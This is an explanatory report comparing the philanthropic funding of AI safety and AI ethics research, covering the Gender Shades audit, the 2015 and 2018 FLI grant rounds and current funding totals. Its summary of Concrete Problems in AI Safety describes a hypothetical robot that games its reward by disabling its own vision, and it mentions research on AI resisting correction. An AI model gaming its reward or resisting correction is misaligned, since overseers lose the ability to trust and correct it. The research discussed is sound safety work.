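# Why existential-risk funders have rarely supported AI ethics research

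## What are AI ethics and AI safety research, and who funds them?

AI ethics research and AI safety research both study the harm that artificial intelligence can do and how to prevent it. AI ethics research covers fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems, mostly those already in use. AI safety research aims to keep AI systems reliable, aligned and under human control, and often focuses on future, more capable systems. Aligning a system means making it pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend, though people disagree about whose intentions should count. A few philanthropists have funded much of AI safety research but little AI ethics research. They choose their AI grants mainly to reduce catastrophic risk, the risk of a global disaster. Many of them worry most about existential risk, the part of catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction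 or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

### An audit: Gender Shades

A typical AI ethics study tests a product already on the market to see which people it works badly for. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research did this for gender classifiers, programs that label a photographed face "male" or "female". They found that lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard test set and 86.2% of another, so a program could score well on either while doing badly on darker faces.

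They therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, with the three lightest types counted as lighter and the three darkest as darker. The researchers then ran the portraits through commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The percentage of wrong answers was as follows.

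| Product | All faces | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A company that published only the first column could call its product ready for sale. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the test set but accounted for at least 61% of each product's errors. Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether poor photographs explained the gap. The pattern held in the South African portraits, which had even lighting and a wide range of skin types. Every error Microsoft's product made on those portraits involved a darker-skinned woman. The cause remained unknown. None of the companies disclosed its training data, and Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that skin colour may be correlated with face shapes or styles of dress and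 hair that were rare in those data.

This kind of study is an algorithmic audit, a structured examination of an AI system against a stated standard, done by its maker or an outsider. It doesn't require forecasts about future AI. AI ethics research also covers issues beyond audits, and Buolamwini and Gebru point to consent and redress as two that higher accuracy would not resolve.

### An agenda: Concrete Problems in AI Safety

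Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, audited no product. They drew up a list of problems for other researchers to work on. Their subject was accidents, cases where a designer had one thing in mind and the system did something harmful that nobody expected. They illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
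- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should bin sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask people about every object it finds.
- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with mopping, but it must never try a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: habits that the robot learned in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

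Side effects and reward hacking come from a badly written objective. Oversight becomes a problem when the designer knows the right objective but can't practically check often whether the system meets it. Safe exploration concerns what goes wrong while the system learns, and distributional shift concerns what goes wrong when conditions differ from its training data.

The discussion of side effects in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is typical of the work. A designer can penalise a robot for breaking vases, but can't list everything it might break. The designer could instead penalise all change, measured as the distance between the room's present state and its starting state, but that would give the robot a reason to stop other people from changing anything. A better baseline is the state the room would have reached had the robot done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define, since a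 robot that goes limp while carrying a heavy box will drop it. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes several more proposals and their faults, and leaves the problem open.

None of this depends on a superintelligent machine. Amodei and colleagues wrote that invoking such extreme scenarios can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and they preferred problems that researchers could test on the systems of 2016. But they expected those problems to become more important as AI systems gained autonomy.

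### Where the two traditions came from

AI ethics research grew up in universities, out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). Ethics researchers tend to trace a system's failures to existing social inequalities, which the software copies and spreads. The remedies they propose include regulation and giving affected people a say in design, as well as better code. One such paper, *Gender Shades*, appeared at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency.

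*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces AI safety research to an institute that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI more capable than people at any cognitive task. Around 2005 the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned to the danger that such a system might pose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom ran a similar centre at Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the worry well known. Many of these people were transhumanists, who look forward to a "post-human" future, and few had a background in technical AI research. From about 2015, people such as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, took the lead. They worked with real machine-learning systems, often inside AI companies, and were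 less pessimistic about solving the technical problem.

Campos and Schiff warn that descriptions like these "oversimplify and mischaracterize many individuals and organizations", and the two studies support their warning. Amodei and colleagues name fairness, privacy and transparency as related topics of "both urgency and great promise". One experiment they propose, a speech recogniser that detects when it is likely to misunderstand an accented speaker, would fit in an AI ethics journal. A face classifier that fails on darker skin because its makers trained it mostly on lighter skin is an example of distributional shift. In the other direction, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the original five problems with real cases to find what the definitions overlook once a system is in use.

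Roytburg and Miller estimated the overlap between the two fields by sorting conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by whether the text matched safety keywords, ethics keywords or both. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had matches for both sets of keywords. Keywords are imprecise, and a single stray match is enough to classify an author as "mixed", so the figure probably overstates the amount of joint work. Still, a funder who wanted to support one field and avoid the other would have trouble separating them by researcher.

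To a newcomer, AI ethics and AI safety could look like hostile camps. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024), an essay by the mathematician Olle Häggström, opens with a talk by Scott Aaronson, an authority on quantum computing who had taken a year's leave to work on safety at OpenAI. Only months before the talk, Aaronson had thought the two terms were nearly synonymous. He had since learned, Häggström reports, that the two communities "despise each other". Aaronson gave the talk in Austin on 14 November 2022, according to Häggström (2022). In the transcript he published, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson contrasts AI ethics with "AI alignment" rather than "AI safety", and by alignment he means the people who fear that a superintelligent AI will kill everyone. He adds that the ethics people are almost all on the political left,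 while the alignment people are often centrists or libertarians, and he wishes for a single field covering every worry from the most immediate to the most speculative.

Häggström, who sympathizes with AI safety, calls Aaronson's quip overly pointed, though truer than one might wish. Aaronson had been in the subject for five months and was joking. His remark is good evidence of how the quarrel struck a newcomer, but it doesn't reliably show how many researchers took part.

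### Effective altruism, longtermism and the funders

Aaronson's hosts were the university's effective altruism club. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and work do the most good. Its adherents consider what would have happened without their contribution. In an example from Campos and Schiff, if ten other teams are pursuing the same line of research as Alice, a grant to Alice may add little, however good her results. Longtermism is the view that effects on the long-term future are a key moral priority. Together, the two views make lowering the chance of human extinction look like an exceptionally good use of money, because extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations. A person can hold either view without the other. Many effective altruists give to malaria prevention, and someone who expects dangerous AI within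 ten years can fear it for the sake of people already alive. Häggström would drop the labels "near-term" and "long-term" for the two fields because many experts now expect the decisive breakthrough so soon.

The largest catastrophic-risk funder in AI is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell 2017). Most of its money has come from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has supported AI safety since 2015, and it also funds work on malaria, lead poisoning, farm animals and housing. Before looking for grants, its staff compare whole causes by importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money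 it already attracts) and tractability (how much additional money could achieve). When they cannot measure a goal, such as a lower probability of catastrophe, they rely on ranking and qualitative judgement.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Outside evaluators, called recommenders, help him choose the grants by assessing applications. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a round with twelve recommenders. Since 2024 the fund has also run separate tracks for fairness and freedom, each with its own recommenders. According to the fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks General Information*, recommenders in all three tracks can consider applications with guaranteed eligibility. The main track has the larger budget.

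The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, both makes grants and campaigns. It published the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development. Its first large gift came from Elon Musk in 2015. One of its grants supported Christiano while he worked on *Concrete Problems*.

The Long-Term Future Fund was smaller than the others but reached people they might miss. *A qualitative case for LTFF* describes it as backing early-stage safety researchers outside the large laboratories and helping people move into careers on existential risk. The fund has closed. Its managers decided to step back and, as they explain in *Closing the LTFF*, thought that donors had trusted them personally. Its parent body, EA Funds, has opened a successor with a similar remit, the Transformative AI Fund, which typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000.

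### Four things that "exclusion" can mean

If one of these funders published a hundred AI grants and none concerned algorithmic fairness, the list alone would not show whether the funder had excluded the topic. The same list could come about in at least four ways.

A funder may have a written rule that excludes AI ethics research, but confirming this requires the rule's wording at the time. EA Funds states a "primary focus on reducing global catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems" on its *Transformative AI Fund* page. This sets a priority but doesn't prohibit other work, so a fairness researcher who could connect her project to such risks would have a case for funding. A funder that compares causes first, as Coefficient Giving does, can also pass over a whole field without a written rule. In that case, the relevant evidence is the funder's reasoning for its choice of causes.

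Fairness researchers may also have applied and received low ratings from evaluators. Lists of grants can't be used to check this because they include only successful applications. One would need the rejected applications, their scores and preferably the evaluators' reasons to see whether the proposals were weak or whether strong ones were rejected because of their subject. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would provide a good test if all its scores were public, because evaluators with different remits can consider the same application.

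Perhaps no AI ethics researchers applied. A count of applications by topic would help test this, as would testimony from people who didn't apply. Some may never have heard of the fund. Others may have read the scope statement and concluded that they had no chance, in which case the statement is partly responsible for the lack of applications. If a funder gives only by invitation, there are no applications to count, and researchers would need to find out whom the staff approached.

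Finally, the researchers may have refused the money. Only actions would show this, such as turning down an offer, returning a grant, or an institute adopting a policy against taking money from certain donors. Harsh words about a donor are not enough, because people do accept money from donors they criticise. Aaronson's remark is even weaker evidence, because two communities that despise each other might produce refusals, but might just as well produce low ratings from hostile evaluators or researchers who never think of applying. Responsibility also differs between these explanations, since a funder can change its own rules or look for applicants but cannot make anyone take the money.

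## What did the early AI risk grant programmes fund?

In January 2015 Elon Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which Musk advised, said that most of it would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy (CSER, 2015). The institute used the gift for two rounds of grants. The 2015 round was broad and included several projects on law and ethics. The 2018 round was limited to research relevant to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Neither round funded a study of discrimination by AI systems already in use.

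### An open call in 2015

The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), invited any project that aimed to make AI "more robust and/or beneficial" instead of more capable. Its example questions went well beyond computer science, and included who is liable when an autonomous system does harm, whether to ban some autonomous weapons, how much privacy people can keep when AI interprets camera footage and shopping records, and how a society with little employment could flourish.

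Two of the institute's grant terms mattered for AI ethics researchers. First, it gave priority to work that would keep AI safe even after AI became far more capable than it was at the time. A project on a near-term problem could share that priority if its solution was likely to be an important first step towards a long-term solution. Second, the institute wanted to fund work that would otherwise go undone, and it warned that projects well suited to government or corporate funding would generally not be good candidates for its grants.

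The institute did not include discrimination among its examples, though it called the list "very incomplete". A proposal like *Gender Shades* would probably have been eligible, but it would have lacked priority unless it could be presented as a step towards making more advanced systems safe.

About 300 researchers and groups asked for a total of $105 million, and the Future of Life Institute chose 37 projects. The institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the total for these projects as $7.1 million, while a later page about the round gives $6.5 million. The individual grants in the annual report add up to $6,704,830, and the shares below are fractions of that sum.

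Most of the projects were technical. Stuart Russell of Berkeley received $342,727, the largest grant to a single research project, to study how a machine could learn what people want by observing them. This is difficult because people often fall short of their own goals. According to Russell's project summary in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, a machine should not conclude that people don't care about curing cancer just because they haven't yet done so. Percy Liang of Stanford received $255,160 for algorithms that detect when conditions no longer match their training data. One of his examples was a self-driving car in a natural disaster. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute received $250,000, partly to build toy models of an AI that has no incentive to resist its programmers' corrections.

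### Eight projects on law, ethics, economics and policy

Eight of the 37 projects were non-technical, though the count depends on the definition. Here, a project is non-technical if its main planned product was analysis, advice or debate about how people and institutions should deal with AI, rather than an algorithm, a proof or a forecast.

| Lead researcher | Subject | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A research centre on policy for advanced AI | 1,500,000 |
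| Michael Wellman, Michigan | Risks that trading algorithms pose to the financial system | 200,000 |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | Workshops on the control of autonomous machines | 180,000 |
| Heather Roff, Denver | Human control of autonomous weapons | 136,918 |
| Michael Wooldridge, Oxford | A code of ethics for AI research | 125,000 |
| Peter Asaro, The New School | Liability for harm done by autonomous agents | 116,974 |
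| Michael Webb, Stanford | Tax and subsidy policy during the move to a fully automated economy | 76,318 |
| Moshe Vardi, Rice | A one-day summit on AI and the future of work | 69,000 |

The eight projects together received $2,404,210, or 36% of the round. The institute had told applicants to expect roughly 20% for policy and 15% for law, ethics and economics, so it spent about what it had planned. This total includes Wallach's workshops and Vardi's summit, which the institute listed under conferences and education. Bostrom's centre received 62% of the $2.4 million. It was a joint venture of Oxford and Cambridge to develop policies for the long term, when AI might exceed human abilities in most areas. The other seven projects received 13% of the round.

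Asaro's project addressed a gap in the law. An AI shopping assistant or a self-driving car may harm someone in a way its makers could not predict, and nobody can sue the machine because it is not a legal person. Asaro planned a book that would distinguish the causal, legal and moral senses in which an artificial agent acts, survey existing approaches to liability and recommend new policy.

Many governments and international organisations wanted "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons but had not settled what the phrase meant. Roff's team set out to define it and to build a public database of semi-autonomous weapons, both existing and in development. Roff described the subject as a pressing issue now, not a problem for the distant future.

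Wellman also proposed to study systems already in use, the algorithms that dominated trading in many financial assets and acted faster than any person could react. He planned to simulate markets full of these algorithms, search the markets for weaknesses that a trader could exploit, and model how a pricing error might spread into a wider panic. He intended the results to inform the design of market rules and regulation.

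Wooldridge's team wanted to give AI researchers a code of ethics like those in medicine. They chose medical AI, autonomous vehicles and automated trading as test cases, and also planned to ask whether a code could reduce the risks of future research into superintelligence.

Some of this work was soon published. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page lists Asaro's paper on liability and one that Wellman co-wrote on the ethics of trading agents. It also lists two publications on differential privacy, a mathematical method for learning from a dataset while revealing little about any one person in it.

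### Building ethics into a machine

The count excludes three other projects about ethics because they aimed to build ethics into software. These projects received $675,000 in total.

Vincent Conitzer of Duke received $200,000 to build an AI system that could make plausible moral judgements. His team thought that most AI systems of the time looked only at the consequences of an action, while people also consider rights, promises, family roles and motives. The team planned to identify these factors using moral philosophy, surveys and machine learning, and then weigh them using game theory and social choice theory. Francesca Rossi of Padua received $275,000 to encode ethical principles as constraints on decisions that people and machines make together. Daniel Weld of the University of Washington received $200,000 for planning algorithms that can recognise harmful side effects. *Concrete Problems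 in AI Safety* illustrates the same problem with a robot that knocks over a vase.

This research is about how a machine should decide, whereas AI ethics researchers more often ask whom a machine has harmed. Answering one question may not help with the other. Even if Conitzer's system weighed promises and privacy as well as a thoughtful person would, it would still make most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women if it relied on a face classifier like those in *Gender Shades*, because those errors occur before any moral reasoning begins. The two subjects do overlap in places. For example, Conitzer's team hoped that people would notice their own partiality by comparing their judgements with the system's.

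### The 2018 round

The institute tightened its terms for the next competition. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) required a successful proposal to relate directly to AGI or explain why it was "a necessary stepping stone" towards safe AGI. This written rule would exclude most AI ethics research. A fairness researcher could still apply, but she would have had to argue that safe AGI depended on her project. In 2015, a near-term project needed only to be a likely first step, and this affected its priority rather than its eligibility.

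The institute said it had narrowed its focus to the problems that AGI would raise because relatively few resources went to them, so it expected to have the most impact there. AI safety had gained many new institutions and possible funders since 2015, but many of them concentrated on immediate or fairly short-term problems with existing kinds of system. In 2015 the institute had planned to spend the rest of Musk's gift on whichever areas turned out to be most promising. It did not claim in the new call that the law and ethics projects had disappointed.

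It still welcomed other disciplines, as long as they addressed AGI. It expected about 70% of the money to go to computer science and related technical fields, up from about half in 2015, and the rest to economics, law, ethics, sociology, policy, education and outreach.

The Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019) records 181 applications for a total of $47 million, and the institute awarded $2 million to ten projects. In *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018), Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the institute, called this grant round "more narrowly focused" than the previous one.

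By the rule used for 2015, two of the ten projects count. They received $500,747, or 25% of the money, and neither studied a system already in use. Allan Dafoe of Yale received $276,000 to study how governments and AI companies might govern advanced AI, including whether they could verify one another's compliance with an agreement. The Anh Han of Teesside University received $224,747 to model a race between AI developers and identify which rewards and penalties would keep them to a safety agreement.

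Josh Tenenbaum of MIT received $150,000 to study how people with different skills coordinate as a team and how machines might learn to do the same, according to the abstracts in the Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*. The project's title, "Reverse Engineering Fair Cooperation", could be mistaken for fairness research. Peter Stone of the University of Texas received $200,000 for a project in the same category as Conitzer's, in which a robot learns morality from human teammates who give it negative feedback when it behaves badly.

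### Looser and stricter counts

The share of "ethics" in these rounds ranges from almost half to nothing, depending on the rule.

| Projects that count | 2015 round | 2018 round |
|---|---|---|
| Law, ethics, economics and policy, plus machine ethics | 11 projects, $3,079,210 (46%) | 3 projects, $700,747 (35%) |
| The same without machine ethics (the rule used above) | 8 projects, $2,404,210 (36%) | 2 projects, $500,747 (25%) |
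| Only those centred on systems already in use | 2 projects, $336,918 (5%) | None |
| Only those on discrimination by such systems | None | None |

Some of these decisions could go the other way. Three projects from 2015 forecast the development of AI or set priorities for safety research, and including them would raise the 36% to 40%. The two projects on systems already in use are Roff's and Wellman's. Adding Asaro's and Wooldridge's, which dealt partly with technologies close to the market, would bring that share to 9%. Perhaps the most debatable exclusion is the project of Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, who received $200,000 to make robots explain their decisions to the people around them. Transparency is a standard subject of AI ethics research, but her project is not counted because its product was to be software.

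None of these adjustments changes the bottom row. The institute therefore funded work on law, ethics and policy more often than "rarely" implies, and work on discrimination less often.

The absence of grants for studying discrimination has different explanations in the two rounds. The institute's own rule largely explains it in 2018. There was no such rule in 2015, when a lack of applicants is a serious possibility. The first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency was not held until 2018. Some applicants also told Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the 2015 round, that they could not tell what kinds of research were eligible. Open Philanthropy saw the rejected proposals but could not publish them, so the public record doesn't show whether any were for studies of discrimination.

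### Open Philanthropy's early choices

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made AI a priority within its programme on global catastrophic risks in March 2015. It followed the institute's competition closely, and Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers, helped review the initial applications. Its staff concluded that the $6 million from Musk's gift would leave good proposals unfunded, and they added $1,186,000.

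They thought it was too early to know which research would matter once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous, so they wanted the round to be broad and hoped to attract experts from different backgrounds. They cited the projects on economic effects and autonomous weapons as examples of the range they had helped to fund. Their own favourites, about which they were not very confident, were mostly technical. These included robustness to changed conditions, well-calibrated uncertainty and early attempts to have machines learn human values.

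Open Philanthropy was also trying to build the field of AI safety research. Its staff thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere, but they worried more that rejection might cause talented applicants to lose interest in the field. A funder with that aim can be open to many disciplines and still judge all of them by how they might help reduce catastrophic risk.

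Open Philanthropy later supported individual doctoral students through its AI Fellowship. The 2021 class included Meena Jagadeesan, who worked partly on fairness in multi-stage systems, where one decision feeds into the next. In hiring, for example, choosing fairly among interviewees does not help people whom an unfair screening step has already removed. Her fellowship shows that an interest in fairness did not disqualify an applicant, but it is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy wanted to fund fairness research, because a fellowship supports a researcher across several topics.

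## How much money does each field receive now?

AI safety research now receives several times as much philanthropic money as AI ethics research. Coefficient Giving, the largest safety funder, committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training and recruiting people), according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The largest sum on the ethics side is a pledge of $500 million over five years from ten American foundations, under the name Humanity AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year, and much of it will pay for things other than research.

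Some estimates are higher. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety field, published a map in October 2026 that puts the field's funding at about $2.9 billion, but her total combines past grants with projections. The main figures for both fields are as follows.

| Field | Payer | Period | Amount | What it counts | How reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Open Philanthropy | To 2023 | $330 million | Its grants for the field so far | Good; scholars citing the funder |
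| Safety | Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security, field-building | Good; funder's own total |
| Safety | Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | The same | Good; funder's own total |
| Safety | Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $1 billion | The same | Funder's forecast |
| Safety | The main funders together | 2025 | About $550 million | Grants for AI safety | Rough; some double counting |
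| Safety | Many donors, on Weiss-Blatt's map | Past and future | About $2.9 billion | Grants, transfers and projections | Poor as a measure of money received |
| Ethics | Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative | 2017–2022 | $26 million | Research and related projects | Total for a finished programme |
| Ethics | Humanity AI | Five years from 2025 | $500 million | Research, advocacy, education, culture | Pledge |
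| Ethics | Humanity AI's pooled fund | May 2026 | $8 million | First grants; another $10 million reserved | Good; funders' own list |
| Ethics | MacArthur Foundation | From late 2025 | $10 million | Its first grants under Humanity AI | Second-hand |
| Ethics | National Science Foundation and partners | 2025 | Over $18 million | Responsible design of AI and other technologies | Second-hand |
| Both | National Science Foundation | Each year | Over $700 million | All AI research | Second-hand; ethics and safety shares unknown |
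| Both | AI companies | Each year | Unknown | Internal safety and responsible-AI teams | No published totals |

### Philanthropy for AI safety

Most of the growth in AI safety funding is recent. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites estimates of about $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017 and about $40 million from effective altruists in 2019. Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy had administered $330 million in grants for the field by 2023. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

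AI is also taking a larger share of the funder's budget. In 2025 the total was just over $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's chief executive (Berger 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*), and AI received about a third of it. In 2026 AI could receive about half, since *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith 2026) reports that the organisation was on track to give away $2 billion across all its causes.

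Coefficient Giving counted its own money, so its totals are the most reliable in the table. But they record commitments, which can cover several years. Its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI and is adding work on its economics. The total for a year with many long grants will therefore be high relative to the research done that year. The category also includes work other than making systems safe, such as Epoch's. But the total may leave out some of Coefficient Giving's AI grants, because it also supports AI policy, which the category's name doesn't mention.

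The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, has the fullest list of the other funders, though its figures are often best guesses. It lists Coefficient Giving at $400 million for 2025, which is higher than the funder's own total because the *Bulletin* uses a different method. It adds up the published grants of two Coefficient Giving funds, including one that covers global catastrophic risks in general, and omits unpublished grants.

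Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, ranks second after Coefficient Giving and directed over $60 million in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million through 89 grants. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave about $30 million, and Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million. The rows total about $550 million, nearly three-quarters of it from Coefficient Giving. This total counts some dollars twice because these funders sometimes give through one another.

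The 2026 figures in the same list add up to about $1.8 billion, but that sum depends heavily on extrapolation. Longview's $350 million comes from doubling its growth in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate based on $130 million in grants so far and a plan to spend $1 billion across all its causes.

Outside estimates of safety funding can be far too low as well as too high. In *Closing the Gap*, the essayist bradleclerc estimated all external funding for AI safety in 2024 at roughly $110 million to $130 million. Coefficient Giving has since reported that it alone provided $168 million.

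### Weiss-Blatt's $2.9 billion

Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture, has spent years tracing the money behind groups that want to strictly regulate or halt advanced AI. Many of these groups campaign but do no research. According to Fortune (2025), she had found that a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism had given more than $1 billion. The donors included Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the exchange FTX. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, cited her research in arguing that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

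The problem with her total is that it includes transfers and projections, not that she is a critic. If a donor gives $10 million to a fund and the fund passes it to a laboratory, a map that includes transfers can count the money twice and show $20 million. Projections add money that nobody has given yet.

Coefficient Giving's $330 million up to 2023 and its totals for 2024 and 2025 add up to about $850 million, ignoring differences in what they cover. Its forecast for 2026 would bring this to more than $1.8 billion, and other funders could account for much of the $1.1 billion needed to reach $2.9 billion. So $2.9 billion is believable as a rough total of money given and expected, but it is much too high for what safety researchers receive in a year, and probably too high for what they have received so far.

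### Philanthropy for AI ethics

The gap was much smaller in 2017. That year LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman gave $10 million to launch the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. Observer reports that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and several foundations joined him to back research on bias, accountability and the development of AI in the public interest. The resulting initiative had $26 million for 2017 to 2022, or roughly $5 million a year. That was more than half of what the AI safety field spent in 2017, if the $9 million estimate is right.

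Humanity AI is far larger, with a commitment of $500 million. Its founders are the Doris Duke, Ford, Kapor, Lumina, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla and Packard foundations, Omidyar Network and the Siegel Family Endowment. They announced it on 14 October 2025 (Omidyar Network, *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society*, 2025) and chose five areas: democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. The security area includes automated decisions about credit and lending, a standard subject of fairness research.

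The $500 million combines "aligned" grants, which each foundation makes from its own budget, with a pooled fund that Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. As bradleclerc points out, the foundations' individual commitments are not listed separately. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the total is new and how much the foundations would have given to similar work anyway.

The grants that can be traced are a small part of the pledge. The Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports that the pooled fund made its first awards on 12 May 2026. Of the $18 million announced, $8 million went to named organisations and $10 million was reserved for an open call. Almeida's *AI Ethics Grants* (2026) reports that MacArthur had already made $10 million in aligned grants, including $2 million each to the AI Now Institute and the Brookings Institution.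 The awards to named organisations and MacArthur's grants total $18 million, under 4% of the pledge. Other members may have paid out more without a public tally.

Only some of the pooled money pays for research. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten awards of $500,000 and one of $3 million. Three of the $500,000 recipients do work that fits AI ethics research fairly well. AI Now studies accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, works with researchers from affected communities. The Partnership on AI brings academics, companies and civil society together for joint research.

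Those three received $1.5 million, or 19% of the $8 million. Other recipients include the Center for Democracy and Technology, for civil-rights advocacy; the Pulitzer Center, which trains journalists to report on AI; Student Defense, which will write guidance for universities; and Kinfolk Tech, which works on memory through art and technology. The $3 million award supports AI Civics, a project to give communities a voice in how AI is built and used. Its first phase will bring people together in public libraries.

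The share rises to 63% under a looser count that treats all the money for Data & Society and TechEquity as research. Data & Society, which leads AI Civics, is a research institute, and TechEquity, another recipient, does both research and advocacy. The true share is probably between the two figures, because an advocacy group can commission a study and a research institute can run a campaign.

MacArthur's president, Palfrey (2025), explains in *Future Problem-Solving* why a general foundation might choose this mix. He argues that companies and a few governments are deciding how AI develops while civil society has too little say. He wants philanthropy to fund people, organisations and movements that can change this. A library meeting or a trained reporter may serve this purpose as well as a research paper. Palfrey leaves existential questions aside as "worthy of attention" but "well-covered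 elsewhere".

### Governments and companies

Counting only philanthropy probably understates ethics funding more than safety funding, because AI ethics research developed in universities, where public agencies pay for much of the research. The American figures here come from Almeida, who writes for a company that sells grant-finding software, so they need checking against official accounts. He says the National Science Foundation spends more than $700 million a year on AI research, and that only a fraction of this goes directly to ethics and social effects.

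The agency's most relevant programme, Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies, made its first awards in 2025, giving more than $18 million to 44 teams. The programme also covers biotechnology and disaster mitigation, so some of that money is for work unrelated to AI. Some of it may also be private money, because the programme's partners include Ford and Siegel, two members of Humanity AI.

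That programme also leaves out some ethics work, such as a computer scientist's study of fair lending funded by an ordinary research grant. If even a tenth of the $700 million went to work like this, that $70 million a year would approach Humanity AI's average annual pledge. The tenth is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real share, but it shows how much the total for ethics depends on that share.

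AI safety also receives public money. The United States and Britain both have government AI safety institutes, though Berger told Smith that such institutes had struggled to keep staff. He said the infrastructure Redwood provides would clearly not exist without philanthropy.

Company spending is the largest unknown. Microsoft and Meta invest heavily in their own responsible-AI teams, according to Almeida, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ safety researchers. These budgets could exceed all the philanthropy in the table. A published budget for a "responsible AI" team would not fully show how much money goes to each field, since the same team might test a product both for bias and for whether it helps users with weapons.

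### Why the totals don't compare

Humanity AI's $500 million pledge covers five years. Spread evenly, it is $100 million a year, which is less than a third of Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2025 and perhaps a tenth of those in 2026. The most common mistake is to compare a multi-year pledge with a single year of grants, as bradleclerc does in describing the $500 million as about four times Open Philanthropy's annual spending on AI safety.

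Labels also make it hard to separate the two fields' funding. Almeida opens his survey of "AI ethics, fairness, and governance research" with three sums, one of which is $40 million from Open Philanthropy for technical safety research. Anyone who added up his figures would count that safety money as ethics funding.

Much AI philanthropy goes to neither field. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million for 163 nonprofits exploring how AI could help with community services, the arts and local journalism. According to Almeida, Google's charitable arm has committed $75 million to AI skills training. Such grants may do good, but trying out a chatbot for housing advice is different from studying whether it treats tenants fairly.

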